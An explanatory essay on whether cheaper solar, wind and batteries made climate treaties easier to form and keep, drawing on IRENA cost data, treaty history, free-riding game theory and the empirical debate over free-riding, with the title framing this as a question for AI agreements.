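# Falling solar, wind and battery costs: did cheaper substitutes ease climate cooperation, and must AI agreements wait for them?

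## What became cheap after 2010, and what states promised in Paris

Since 2010, solar power, wind power and batteries have become so cheap that they undercut most new fossil-fuel power. This raises the question of whether lower prices made states readier to promise and deliver cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, or whether states built clean energy for their own reasons and would have done so without a treaty. The answer bears on whether states must wait for safe AI systems to become cheap before they agree to restrain dangerous ones.

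Carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas warms the whole planet, whichever country burns the fuel. Governments have negotiated about this since they adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) in 1992, and for much of that time clean power cost far more than the power it would replace. A solar farm is a *substitute* for a coal plant because it provides most of the same benefits with less harm. *Restraint* means giving up or limiting the harmful activity, such as by closing the coal plant. This distinction matters to much of the dispute because a state can do either without the other.

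### What a megawatt-hour costs

Energy analysts compare power plants by their levelised cost of electricity (LCOE), which is a plant's lifetime cost divided by its lifetime output, both discounted. Discounting means that a dollar or a megawatt-hour (MWh) ten years away counts for less than one today, because whoever paid for the plant has to earn a return in the meantime. LCOE is usually given in dollars per MWh, and an American household uses roughly one MWh a month.

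*Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) reports world averages for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), an intergovernmental body that collects cost data from individual projects. On those averages, one kilowatt of solar panels in a large plant cost $667 to install in 2025 and about $12 a year to run. It produces 16.5% of what it would in permanent full sun, or about 1.45 MWh a year. If it lasts 25 years and investors want a 5% return, the discounted running costs come to about $172, which brings the lifetime cost to $839. The discounted output is 20.4 MWh. Dividing the lifetime cost by this output gives a levelized cost of electricity (LCOE) of about $41 per MWh, close to the $44 that IRENA reports as the actual world average.

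Almost all the money is spent up front, so the cost of the power depends heavily on the return that investors demand. If they demanded no return, the same panels would deliver power at $27.

IRENA's record since 2010, in 2025 dollars, looks like this:

| Technology | 2010 | 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, large plants (LCOE per MWh) | $408 | $44 | 89% |
| Onshore wind (LCOE per MWh) | about $115 | $33 | 71% |
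| Offshore wind (LCOE per MWh) | $208 | $78 | 63% |
| Four-hour battery (installed cost per kilowatt-hour stored) | about $2,600 | $140 | about 95% |

A four-hour battery can run at full power for four hours before it is empty. Batteries are the only item in the table still getting cheaper quickly, with a drop of close to 30% in 2025.

The timing of the solar fall matters for everything that follows. Solar power cost $134 per MWh in 2015, the year of the Paris Agreement. It had therefore already lost two thirds of its 2010 cost when the delegates met, and it lost two thirds of what remained over the following decade. Since 2023 it has hardly moved. Dardour and colleagues expect further declines to 2035, but slower ones: about 40% off the installed cost of solar and 20% off onshore wind. (Why costs fell, and how much of the credit belongs to governments, is a separate argument.)

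More than 90% of the large renewable projects that came online in 2025 produced power more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant in the same market, partly because gas power has become more expensive. A shortage of gas turbines, made worse by demand from data centres, roughly doubled the cost of building a gas plant in the United States. New gas power now costs close to $100 per MWh in Germany, Italy and Japan.

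### What the averages hide

China is the biggest reason to be careful with the world averages. It installed close to two thirds of the world's new solar capacity in 2025 and builds more cheaply than almost anyone. Without China, the average rises from $44 to $55 per MWh for solar and from $33 to $51 for onshore wind. In the United States, new gas is still cheaper than new solar on IRENA's averages, at around $53 per MWh compared with $62.

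The cost of capital varies even more than the cost of equipment. LCOE includes it as the discount rate, but a world average hides this variation. IRENA assumed rates of 3.8% for Europe and 12% for Africa in *91% of New Renewable Projects Now Cheaper Than Fossil Fuels Alternatives* (2025). With those rates in the worked case above, the same panels in the same sunshine would produce power at $37 per MWh in Europe and $67 in Africa. Real projects differ in other ways too. IRENA found that onshore wind cost about $52 per MWh on both continents in 2024, though financing made up a much larger share of the cost in Africa. Still, a country that borrows at 12% has seen a smaller price fall than the headline figure suggests.

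LCOE excludes costs outside the plant, such as building new transmission lines and balancing supply and demand from minute to minute. It also treats a MWh at noon in June as equal to a MWh on a January evening, although buyers value them differently. In Germany, where many solar farms produce at midday, the average solar MWh now sells for about half the average market price.

*24/7 renewables* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) estimates the cost of electricity from solar farms with enough batteries to run day and night at a set of sunny sites. Its model adds batteries and surplus panels until the system meets 95% of a constant demand over a year. The cost was above $100 per MWh in 2020, and by 2025 it was between $54 and $82 at good sites. New coal power in China costs $70 to $85 per MWh, and new gas power there generally costs more than $100.

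In their case of a 100-megawatt plant near Las Vegas, power straight from the panels costs $43 per MWh. Making it 95% reliable takes 592 megawatt-hours of batteries, which add $40, and another 62 megawatts of panels, which add $29, for a total of $113. Batteries alone work well up to about 86% reliability. Beyond that, each extra percentage point requires storage for rare runs of cloudy days, and the cost rises sharply.

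So round-the-clock solar is now competitive with new fossil power, but only in sunny places with cheap equipment. Dardour and colleagues used a single year of weather data for each site, which may miss the worst stretches, and their 95% leaves a remainder that other sources have to supply. Both limits could make their cost estimate too low, but it probably errs more in the other direction, because a real grid can pool wind, sun, hydropower and imports and doesn't need every plant to be steady by itself. Their figure is therefore closer to a ceiling on the cost of coping with variable output. IRENA exists to promote renewable energy, so its emphasis calls for some caution, but the research firm BloombergNEF, working separately, also finds wind or solar to be the cheapest new large-scale power across the main markets.

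### What the Paris Agreement asks of states

States adopted the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* in December 2015, with the shared goal of holding warming well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and trying for 1.5 °C. Under Article 4, each party writes its own climate pledge, called a *nationally determined contribution* (NDC), instead of being assigned a share of the work. Parties submit a new NDC every five years, and each should go further than the one before.

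Under Article 4, a party "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" NDCs that it "intends to achieve", and it shall pursue domestic measures with that aim. It must therefore make a pledge and try to meet it, but the article does not oblige it to succeed.

Every five years, beginning in 2023, the parties also hold a *global stocktake* to assess their collective progress toward the temperature goal. The result should inform the next round of NDCs, but the stocktake does not rate individual states. Article 15 establishes a committee of experts to help with implementation and encourage compliance, but the committee cannot penalize a state that misses its target. The remaining pressure comes from publicity, since every pledge is in a public registry where other governments, journalists and voters can read it.

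In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, advised that parties are not entirely free to decide what goes into their own NDCs. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025), the judges held that each party must do its utmost to make its pledge as ambitious as possible, and that the standard depends partly on how much the party has emitted in the past. Campaigners and vulnerable states can cite the opinion in their arguments, but it does not bind governments, as Carbon Brief pointed out in *ICJ*.

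The 1997 Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) worked on the opposite principle. Industrialised countries negotiated a cap for each of them and wrote the caps into the treaty as legal obligations. Developing countries, including China and India, had no caps. *An Introduction to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Mechanism*, by the UNFCCC secretariat, describes the procedure for states that exceeded their caps. After a final review of its emissions, a state had 100 days to buy enough permits from others to cover any excess. If it still fell short, an enforcement branch declared it in breach, barred it from selling permits, and required it to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period.

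On paper, the Kyoto Protocol was far stricter than Paris. In practice, the main penalty for missing a target was a deduction from a future cap, and no state had to accept a future cap. A state could also leave, as Canada announced it would in 2011. The designers of Paris gave up binding targets and got nearly every country to take part, with pledges that each found acceptable. A persistent worry is that those pledges may amount to no more than what each state was going to do anyway.

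### Why states hold back

Both treaties face the problem of *free-riding*, in which a state benefits from other states' cuts without making its own. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers for two states of equal size, A and B. If either state cuts its emissions, each state gains 4 from a more stable climate, but the state that makes the cut pays its full cost of 6. Each cell lists A's result first and B's second.

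| | B cuts | B does not cut |
|---|---|---|
| **A cuts** | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| **A does not cut** | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

If state B cuts emissions, state A gets 2 by cutting too and 4 by not cutting. If B does not cut, A gets −2 by cutting and 0 by not cutting. A therefore does better by not cutting, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so neither cuts and both get 0, when they could have had 2 each. A promise to cut does not change these payoffs unless a state is penalized for breaking it, and there is no world government to impose the penalty.

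If the cost of cutting falls from 6 to 3, each state does better by cutting, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the other state also cuts, and 1 instead of 0 if the other doesn't. Cutting becomes the better choice once its cost falls below 4, which is what each state gains from its own cut. This is the *adoption threshold*, the cost below which a state adopts the substitute regardless of what others do.

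This example can support either side of the argument about climate cooperation. Cheaper technology led two free-riding states to cut emissions, but at a cost of 3 each would have cut without a treaty. A treaty can help only when the cost is between 4 and 8, because both states then gain from cutting together but neither gains from cutting alone. In that range, each also has a reason to cheat. The table leaves out, among other things, cleaner air at home, payments between states, and the fact that governments meet every year and remember who did what. Formal models add some of these back, and their results depend on which ones they include.

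### Pledging, delivering and giving up

The single act called "cut" in the table covers three acts in real climate politics. A cheap substitute might change any of them without affecting the others.

A state can pledge larger cuts without raising its *ambition*, which here means how far the pledge goes beyond what the state's existing policies would achieve anyway. Suppose a government is on course to emit 100 units in 2030 and pledges 90. Its ambition is 10. If solar panels then get cheaper and power companies buy them for their own profit, expected emissions fall to 92, and the same pledge has an ambition of only 2. To keep its ambition at 10, the government would have to pledge 82. A lower target in a new NDC is therefore weak evidence of greater effort when technology has been lowering expected emissions.

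A state can *deliver* more of what it pledged. The government in the example now has an easy task and will probably keep its word. An outsider who looked only at the final emissions could not tell whether the pledge or the price led the state to build solar farms. To find out, the outsider would have to estimate what the state would have built without the pledge.

A state can also *give up* the harmful activity, which is restraint in the strict sense: shutting coal plants, refusing new oil fields, ending subsidies for petrol. Cheap solar power makes this easier, but the state still has to do it. If demand for electricity grows by 10 units and new solar farms supply all 10, the coal plants burn as much as before. Emissions fall only when clean energy replaces fossil energy, which energy researchers call *displacement*. A country can even run its own grid on solar power and keep exporting coal,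 because the emissions count against the country that burns it. China has built clean energy much faster than it has given up coal. Dardour and colleagues report that it added 440 gigawatts of renewable capacity in 2025, well over half of what was added worldwide, and still drew nearly half of its electricity from coal.

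## The view that cheaper substitutes make agreements easier

The example of two free-riding states illustrates this view. Neither state made a cut when it cost 6, but both did when it cost 3. A government that can replace coal with something almost as cheap asks little of its voters, gains little by cheating and risks less by going first. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, took this position in 2014. Harstad, Lancia and Russo (2019), in *Compliance Technology and Self-Enforcing Agreements*, quote its judgment that policies to make clean technology cheaper "can increase incentives for countries to comply with international climate obligations".

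In the strongest version of this view, governments don't have to wait for prices to fall. They can pay for research together and push prices down until no state needs persuading.

All of this assumes that free-riding holds states back. Those who think states built clean energy for their own reasons reject that assumption. But even if free-riding is the whole problem, a cheaper substitute does not always make a treaty easier. In the simplest model, most of the fall in the substitute's cost makes a treaty harder.

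### Ten states and one clean technology

Suppose ten identical states can each adopt a clean technology or do without it. Every adoption gives each of the ten states a benefit of 1 and costs the adopter *c*. (The two-state example has the same form, with *c* falling from 1.5 to 0.75.) The economist Scott Barrett used a game of this kind in *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies* (2006) to ask whether a technology treaty could do better than the Kyoto Protocol.

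The adoption threshold here is 1, and the ten states together gain from an adoption whenever *c* is below 10. A treaty can therefore help when *c* is between 1 and 10.

Suppose each state first decides whether to join a treaty. The members then act in their joint interest, and each outsider acts in its own. With *k* members, one adoption brings the group a benefit of *k* and costs it *c*, so the members adopt only if *k* is at least *c*.

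To predict how many states will join an agreement, economists look for a *stable coalition*, a group that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, trace this test to a 1983 study of price-fixing cartels, which also struggle to keep their members.

Suppose *c* is 6.3. Seven members will adopt, because 7 is more than 6.3, and each gets 0.7. If one leaves, the other six stop adopting because 6 is less than 6.3, and the leaver gets 0 instead of 0.7. With eight members, a state could leave and the other seven would still adopt, so the leaver would get 7 instead of 1.7. The stable treaty therefore has seven members. In general, the size of the stable coalition is the smallest whole number not below *c*.

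| Cost *c* | States that adopt | Each adopter gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten | Total if all ten adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 | 7 | 0.7 | 7 | 25.9 | 37 |
| 2.3 | 3 | 0.7 | 3 | 23.1 | 77 |
| 1.2 | 2 | 0.8 | 2 | 17.6 | 88 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.1 | none left | 91 | 91 |

As the technology's cost falls from 6.3 to 1.2, the number of states that adopt it falls from seven to two, and the world as a whole ends up worse off. Once the cost drops below 1, all ten states adopt it at once, without a treaty.

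The reason is that the threat of collapse keeps members in a treaty of this type. When the technology is expensive, adopting it is worthwhile for members only if nearly everyone takes part, so each member knows that the treaty would fail if it left. When the technology is cheap, a handful of states will adopt it anyway, and everyone else can leave it to them.

*Climate Treaties and Backstop Technologies* (Barrett, 2010) models 100 states that can buy machines to remove carbon dioxide from the air. When removing a unit costs 79.5 times what each state gains from it, 80 states sign the treaty and the total gain is 16,400. When the ratio drops to 19.5, only 20 sign and the total gain falls slightly to 16,100. By Barrett's formula, full participation would have brought 20,500 in the expensive case and 80,500 in the cheap one, so the treaty's share of the possible gain fell from four fifths to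 one fifth.

Rubio (2015), in *Sharing R&D Investments in Breakthrough Technologies to Control Climate Change*, similarly summarizes Barrett's 2006 paper as finding that a treaty can attract many members only when it does not make everyone much better off. High membership may therefore mean that little is at stake, and few countries may join a treaty even when the technology is very good.

### How much depends on the yes-or-no choice

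Few climate decisions are a simple choice between adopting a technology and not adopting it. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, works through a standard alternative in which each state chooses how much to cut its emissions, and each further unit cut costs more than the last. In that model, at most three states join an agreement, whatever the price of the technology.

A numerical example shows why, with units chosen so that each unit of cuts gives every other state a benefit of 1. In a treaty with four members, each member cuts 3 units more than it would alone, at a net cost of 4.5. A member that leaves saves that 4.5. The other three then have one fewer member's benefit to consider, so each cuts one unit less. The leaver loses only 3 from this, so it gains by leaving. With three members, each cuts 2 extra units at a net cost of 2, and a leaver would also lose 2, so it gains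 nothing by leaving. If technology halves the cost of cuts, members cut twice as much, and the saving and the loss from leaving both double, so cheaper cuts don't change whether a state gains by leaving.

Barrett also finds that at most three of the 100 states in his model join the treaty. It raises total cuts from 100 to 106 units, while full cooperation would raise them to 10,000. The limit of three depends on the particular cost curve and is not a forecast. But in both models, a moderate fall in cost does not increase membership.

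Both also assume that a state thinking of leaving expects the others to stay. A more farsighted government would ask whether its exit might lead others to leave, and Harstad describes how this can hold much larger treaties together. Applying his reasoning to the ten-state game, and assuming that a state which leaves cannot come back, changes the lesson considerably. At a cost of 2.3, a treaty with three members is stable, as before. Treaties with four or five members are not, but one with six is, because if one state left, two more would follow, and the first would end up with 3 instead of 3.7. A treaty with nine members is stable for the same reason. At a cost of 1.2, a treaty with all ten can be stable. At 6.3, the only stable number is still seven.

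Among farsighted states, a cheaper technology can support a bigger treaty, but it may not, since small treaties remain stable alongside the large ones. *Cleaner Technologies and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements* (Benchekroun and Ray Chaudhuri, 2015) studies farsighted states in a different model and finds that cleaner technology can help or hurt the chances of an agreement. A small improvement in the technology can also make the stable number of members jump.

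Whether cheaper technology attracts members to an agreement seems to depend on what governments believe the others will do if one of them leaves, and price alone does not determine that.

### Paying for research together

In the ten-state game, the outcome changes abruptly at *c* = 1, because below that cost states adopt the technology out of self-interest. In a treaty, states could therefore promise money for research to bring the cost below 1, rather than promise to adopt the technology while it is still expensive.

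The economists Michael Hoel and Aart de Zeeuw developed this idea in 2010 as a reply to Barrett. As Rubio describes their model, the cost of adopting the technology falls as states' total spending on research rises, and every state benefits from the results, whether or not it paid. The states cooperate only on the research, and each decides for itself whether to adopt.

In a simplified case, the technology costs 2.3, as in the second row of the table, and a research programme costing 50 would bring that down to 0.9. All ten states would then adopt it and gain 9.1 each, or 91 in total. No state would pay 50 alone to gain 9.1, and five states wouldn't pay it together, since their combined gain is 45.5. Six states would gain 54.6, so six will pay. Each contributes 8.3 and comes out 0.8 ahead. If one dropped out, the programme would collapse, so none does. The other four states pay nothing and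 each gain the full 9.1.

The total gain after paying for the research is 41, compared with 23.1 from a treaty to adopt the technology at its old price. The four outsiders still free-ride and do far better than the six funders, but this matters less because the outsiders adopt the technology too.

The plan works only if the research costs less than the 91 that everyone together stands to gain, and if enough states fund it. If the programme cost less than 9.1, a single state would pay for it without a treaty. Most importantly, the research has to bring the technology's cost below the threshold. If the six states spend their 50 and the technology's cost stops at 1.2, the ten may fall back on an adoption treaty. Only two states would then join, and the total gain would be 17.6 before subtracting the cost of the research. They would have done better to leave the technology at 2.3. This is a serious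 weakness, because a government considering such a programme in, say, 2005 could not have known how far the price of solar panels would fall.

Members could also keep some of the benefit for themselves. In Rubio's model, members of a research treaty share everything they learn, and outsiders pick up only part of it, so a state that leaves must spend more on its own research than it did as a member. Rubio finds that a treaty including every state can be stable, provided that climate damage is severe enough to justify a technology with no emissions at all and that outsiders don't learn too much for free. His result is more hopeful than Barrett's because full membership in his model can come with large gains.

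Solar panels meet the second condition poorly. Anyone can buy one and get most of the benefit of decades of research. A research club works best for technologies that are hard to copy or trade, and cheap, mass-produced goods tend to be easy to copy and trade.

Other models of exclusive benefits involve the same trade-off between holding a club together and getting the most out of it. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation*, compare a treaty that rewards members through benefits such as shared technology and lower tariffs to one that penalises outsiders. The two treaties hold together groups of similar size, but rewards leave the states richer and penalties cut emissions more. In their simulations, the stable group also shrinks as the planet warms, because members respond by cutting emissions harder, which makes staying outside more attractive. They take the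 growth of clean energy as given, so they do not directly test whether cheaper clean power would offset this shrinkage.

Researchers have tested this with simulations of actual world regions, and the results conflict. Rubio's review, now more than ten years old, lists three studies in which adding technology to a treaty helped membership and two with more pessimistic results.

### Technologies that work better when others use them

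Barrett made one important exception to his pessimism, for technologies that become more valuable, or cheaper to use, as more states adopt them. A ship that runs on ammonia is of little use if the ports on its route don't sell ammonia. *Getting to Zero* (Barrett 2022) gives shipping as an example, along with synthetic aviation fuel and new processes for making steel and aluminium.

In a modified version of the ten-state game, adopting costs a state 3, minus 0.3 for each other state that has adopted. Each adoption still gives every state a benefit of 1. A lone adopter would pay 3 to gain 1, so no state moves first. But once seven states have adopted, the cost to the next is 0.9, so it adopts out of self-interest. When all ten have adopted, each pays only 0.3 and none wants to go back.

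There are now two outcomes in which no state regrets its choice, one where nobody adopts and one where everybody does. Economists call this a *coordination game*, in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose, as when drivers choose which side of the road to use. The treaty now has much less to do. It can take effect once seven states have signed, so that no government risks being the only adopter. After that it needs no penalties, because a state that quit would only hurt itself.

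Research also needs to cut the cost by less here. If the technology cost 5 for a lone adopter, it would still cost 2.3 when everyone else used it, and each state would prefer to stay out. Cutting the lone adopter's cost from 5 to 3 is enough to change that, so research doesn't have to bring it anywhere near 1. Barrett makes this central to his proposal, arguing that governments should choose research projects partly for their power to turn a free-riding problem into a coordination problem.

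Getting to the tipping point can still be hard. The abstract of a related talk, *"Getting to Zero" Requires a "Big Push"*, proposes trade measures to reach a critical mass of adopters. Expectations also matter, because a state will hold back if it expects the others to. Narita and Wagner (2017), in *Strategic uncertainty, indeterminacy, and the formation of international environmental agreements*, see this as a reason for long-term targets. A distant goal that nobody can enforce may still persuade governments and investors that a switch is coming.

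This applies only partly to solar power, wind and batteries. A solar panel works just as well in the first country to install one as in later ones. Electric cars come closer, because drivers need chargers and repair shops, including on both sides of any border they cross. Manufacturing also has a worldwide effect, since each state's purchases help make the next state's cheaper. But that gives states a reason to wait as well as a reason to join in, because later buyers pay less and the price stays low even if the early buyers stop. A state that waits to adopt a shipping fuel gets no such reward if every other state waits too.

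### Keeping a promise once made

The view that cheap substitutes help is best supported when it comes to keeping states in compliance with a treaty, rather than getting them to join. A state that cheats has an advantage over one that never joined, because the other members keep making their cuts until they notice.

In Harstad's model, states endlessly renew two promises, to build a certain amount of clean capacity and to keep emissions below a certain level. In each period they build first and burn fuel afterwards. If any state breaks either promise, all of them permanently return to what they would have done without a treaty. A state therefore weighs the immediate gain from breaking a promise against the loss of all future cooperation, and its choice depends on its patience. Harstad measures patience with a *discount factor*, δ, which is the weight a state puts on the next period compared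 with this one. A δ of 0.5 means that a gain next period counts half as much as the same gain today.

Two costs matter. One is *κ*, which describes how expensive it is to build clean capacity. The other is *b*, which describes how much it hurts a state to use less energy than it would like. Harstad asks how patient states must be to sustain the best possible agreement, and gives a condition for each promise:

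- To keep the promise on emissions, δ must be at least κ / (b + 2κ).
- To keep the promise to build, δ must be at least (b − κ) / 2b.

The condition for limiting emissions becomes easier to meet as clean capacity gets cheaper. A state with plenty of solar and wind power gains little from burning extra coal, so it needs little patience to refrain.

Cheaper clean capacity has the opposite effect on the condition on building. Suppose a state skips its investment and the others find out before they burn their fuel. They would like to retaliate by emitting more, but they have already built their clean capacity and have little use for extra coal, so the cheat benefits from their low emissions for the rest of the period. The cheaper clean capacity is, the more of it they have built and the weaker their immediate response.

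The table gives the required patience at several cost levels. It also shows the share of the emission cut that comes from clean capacity under the best agreement. The rest comes from lower energy use.

| Cost of clean capacity, κ / b | Share of cut from clean capacity | δ needed to keep emissions promise | δ needed to keep building promise | δ needed for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 0.44 | 0 | 0.44 |
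| 1 | 50% | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

States need the least patience when κ is half of *b*, where both conditions give a threshold of 0.25. If clean capacity becomes cheaper than this, the promise on emissions gets still easier to keep, but the promise to build becomes the harder of the two.

If a period lasts five years, a δ of 0.25 corresponds to discounting the future at about 32% a year, and a δ of 0.5 to about 15%. Even at the extremes of cost, the model never requires a δ above 0.5, so a government as patient as an ordinary company would meet the requirement. Harstad and colleagues, however, consider it unrealistic to assume that states are patient enough to sustain the best agreement, and elections give some support to their doubt.

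The conditions are also optimistic, because they assume that other states always detect cheating and never forgive it. In Harstad's simpler model, which has no investment, states need a δ of at least 0.5 if others are sure to notice cheating. The same calculation gives 0.67 if others notice half the time and 0.8 if they notice a quarter of the time.

States that lack the required patience have to settle for a weaker agreement. Harstad finds that if clean capacity is expensive, the treaty should make states build more of it than their emissions would otherwise justify, because a state that owns extra wind farms is less tempted to cheat later. Harstad and colleagues add that the most reluctant states should build the most because they are the most likely to cheat, and they contrast this with the usual instinct to ask less of such states. By the same reasoning, a treaty should limit investments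 that make pollution more attractive. They point to Canada, which built up its capacity to extract oil from tar sands and then withdrew from Kyoto.

If clean capacity is cheap and states are impatient, the model's advice reverses, and states should build *less* than they would like so that they can still threaten to burn more fuel if someone cheats. It's hard to imagine a government restricting solar farms to maintain a threat to pollute. States can also retaliate in other ways, such as with tariffs, and a treaty that used them would avoid much of this problem. The effect of clean capacity on the temptation to cheat seems the more robust half of the result, since it doesn't depend on how states punish each other.

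### When building early backfires

Harstad has two further warnings for states that hope to make cooperation easier by building clean energy first.

When one state builds wind farms and emits less, other states may respond by emitting more, which economists call *leakage*. In his model, each additional tonne of carbon dioxide does more harm than the one before it, so one state's cut makes an extra tonne from anyone else slightly less harmful, and the others have less reason to limit their emissions. In a case with ten states, where *b* is ten times the rate at which each state's harm per tonne rises, a state that builds 100 units of clean capacity lowers its own emissions by 95. Each of the nine others raises its emissions by 5, so world emissions fall by only 50. The builder foresees this and has less reason to build.

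Governments probably don't adjust their emissions so finely to each other's wind farms, and the effect disappears if every tonne does equal harm. But leakage can also happen through trade, when factories or fuel sales move to countries with looser rules. Barrett cites a 2012 study by Aichele and Felbermayr, who estimated that Kyoto reduced emissions inside the countries with caps by 7% but did not reduce global emissions. Benchekroun and Ray Chaudhuri (2014), in *Transboundary pollution and clean technologies*, show that states that adopt a cleaner technology may even increase production so much that total emissions rise. This effect is strongest when damage is high and the pollution decays slowly, as with carbon dioxide.

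The other warning is that governments will build less clean capacity before treaty talks if they expect it to weaken their bargaining position. Suppose negotiators agree that each of two similar countries may use 100 units of energy. One has already built 40 units of clean capacity and the other has built 10, so the first gets an emissions cap of 60 and the second gets 90. The country that built more ends up with the tighter cap, and the one that built less can argue that cuts would be too painful. Economists call this the *hold-up problem*. Harstad finds that states may then invest even less than they would with no treaty in prospect, and that a series of short agreements can leave everyone worse off than no agreement.

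He points to a 2008 *New York Times* report on leaders who wanted concessions in the climate talks. They complained that countries such as Denmark had a built-in advantage because they already relied more on renewable energy.

Cheaper technology makes this problem less serious. In Harstad's model, short agreements do more harm than good only if clean capacity is expensive enough, and the danger is greater if that capacity lasts a long time. When a wind farm pays for itself, a government loses little by building it before the talks. Longer commitments also help, because states can invest for years before the next negotiation, and so do tighter caps when commitments are short. Under the Paris Agreement, each state writes its own NDC, so the others can't respond to its early effort by imposing a stricter cap, even though renewing pledges every five years might seem to invite hold-up.

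Hold-up can even help a treaty to grow. Suppose a country refuses to join, and the other members sign only a short agreement in the hope that it will join the next one. Everyone invests less in the meantime, and the extra emissions also harm the country that stayed out, which makes refusing less attractive. Harstad gives formulas for how large a group this threat can hold together. With a δ of 0.8, the maximum is three states when κ is five times *b*, eleven when the two are equal, and nineteen when κ is 0.9 times *b*. It then falls to fifteen at 0.5 and eleven at 0.1, because the members come to depend so heavily on clean investment that they would rather sign a long agreement without the missing state than accept a short one. As with the patience needed to keep a promise, a fairly cheap substitute helps the treaty more than a very expensive or very cheap one. These are upper limits, though,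 and the same states could also end up in a group of two or three.

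## The view that states built clean energy for their own reasons

Governments answer to coal companies, miners, solar manufacturers and voters, who want different things. A state may build clean energy because powerful groups at home profit from it, or because it wants cleaner air and less imported fuel, as China, India and Pakistan do. It may also refuse to cut emissions for reasons other than free-riding. The treaty models treat each state as a single decision-maker, so a government that refuses to cut looks like a free-rider.

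The political scientists Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, argue that this describes most climate politics. They looked for signs of free-riding in statistics, archives and interviews with senior policymakers, and found less evidence for the theory than its influence would suggest. They conclude that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do or whether a treaty is in force. In their view, the main obstacle is *distributive conflict* within each country, between those who gain from climate policy and those who lose.

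Suppose that closing a coal plant would save ten million people $20 each a year in medical bills and cost the plant's owner and workers $150 million. The country would come out $50 million ahead, before counting any benefit to the climate, so it has a reason to close the plant whatever other countries do. The plant may well stay open anyway, because few people will campaign over $20, while the owner can hire lobbyists and the workers can vote together. A promise by other countries to close their own plants wouldn't change any of these sums, though a foreign observer who saw the state doing nothing about its emissions might call it a free-rider.

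### Acting alone and still doing too little

Aklin and Mildenberger draw two predictions from free-riding theory. States should cut emissions when others do and stop when others stop. They should also do little without an agreement that restrains free-riders.

Some history fits neither prediction. Finland, Norway and Sweden were all taxing carbon by 1991, a year before governments adopted the UNFCCC. After the United States abandoned the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, the European Union ratified it anyway and opened a carbon market in 2005.

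Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) reply in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action* that standard models of free-riding make neither prediction, so this kind of history can't be evidence against them. To see why, suppose again that there are two equal states, but that each can choose how much to cut. Each unit cut by either state is worth 4 to each state. A state's first unit costs it 0.5, its second 1.5, its third 2.5, and so on.

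A state acting alone makes four units of cuts, because the fourth costs 3.5 and the fifth would cost 4.5. Each unit is worth 8 to the two states together, so each state should make eight units of cuts, the last of which costs 7.5.

| What the states do | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Each cuts 4 | 24 | 24 |
| Each cuts 8 | 32 | 32 |
| A cuts 8, B cuts 4 | 16 | 40 |

Without a treaty, each state cuts 4, half of what it should. Cutting 4 is the best choice for each whether the other cuts nothing, 4 or 8, so neither is matching the other. They are still free-riding, because B does best when A cuts 8 and B cuts only 4. In models with leakage, a state does less when others do more, which is the opposite of matching.

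Kennard and Schnakenberg seem right about the logic. Sweden's carbon tax shows that a state will do something alone, but not that it does enough. States do match each other in models like Harstad's, where they punish cheating by ending cooperation. If that threat works, though, nobody sees it carried out.

In the title of their rejoinder, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023), Aklin and Mildenberger keep the burden of proof on those who defend the free-riding explanation. They have a point too. If free-riding is compatible with both a state that acts alone and a state that does nothing, it is hard to say what would count against it. Their original article also claims that free-riding and distributive conflict often lead to the same observable behaviour, which weakens the case for their own explanation as much as the case for free-riding.

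### Do large countries do more?

A fair test of free-riding models needs a prediction that they make and other explanations don't. *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues, 2022) identifies one based on country size.

A government that cares only about its own people should charge polluters for the harm that a tonne of carbon dioxide does inside its borders. If countries differ only in population, that gives the formula

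τ = P × b′(A),

where τ is the country's carbon price, P is its population and b′(A) is the benefit to each person of one more tonne of cuts, given the world's total cuts A. Everyone on Earth shares the same b′(A), so a country with twice the population should have twice the carbon price. This holds whatever the cost of cutting emissions. A government that cared about everyone in the world would use the world's population for P, and the size of its own country would make no difference.

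Allowing for treaties increases the predicted lead of the biggest countries, because in Schmidt and colleagues' version of the usual membership game, at most two countries join a treaty and the largest is always one of them.

They illustrate the prediction with three rich countries. The table adds the prices the formula implies if a tonne of emissions does an illustrative $100 of harm worldwide, spread evenly over 7.8 billion people. The actual prices are averages over all of a country's emissions, counting the price of untaxed emissions as zero.

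| Country | Population, 2020 | Price implied by pure self-interest | Actual price, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 331 million | $4.20 | $0.73 |
| Japan | 126 million | $1.60 | $1.93 |
| Sweden | 10 million | $0.13 | $67.40 |

Sweden's carbon price is hundreds of times what self-interest would justify in this model. The American price is lower than even a completely selfish United States should choose, so free-riding alone can't explain it, but opposition from groups that would lose from a higher price could explain it.

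Three countries are a small sample, so Schmidt and colleagues compared carbon prices with population in 195 countries, counting those without a carbon price as zero. For each extra percentage point of the world's population, the carbon price was 22 cents *lower*, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49). They also found no significant relationship after dropping China and India, or among 45 European countries. The same was true of the 40 countries with a carbon price, even after adjusting for income, quality of government, dependence on fossil fuels and four other factors.

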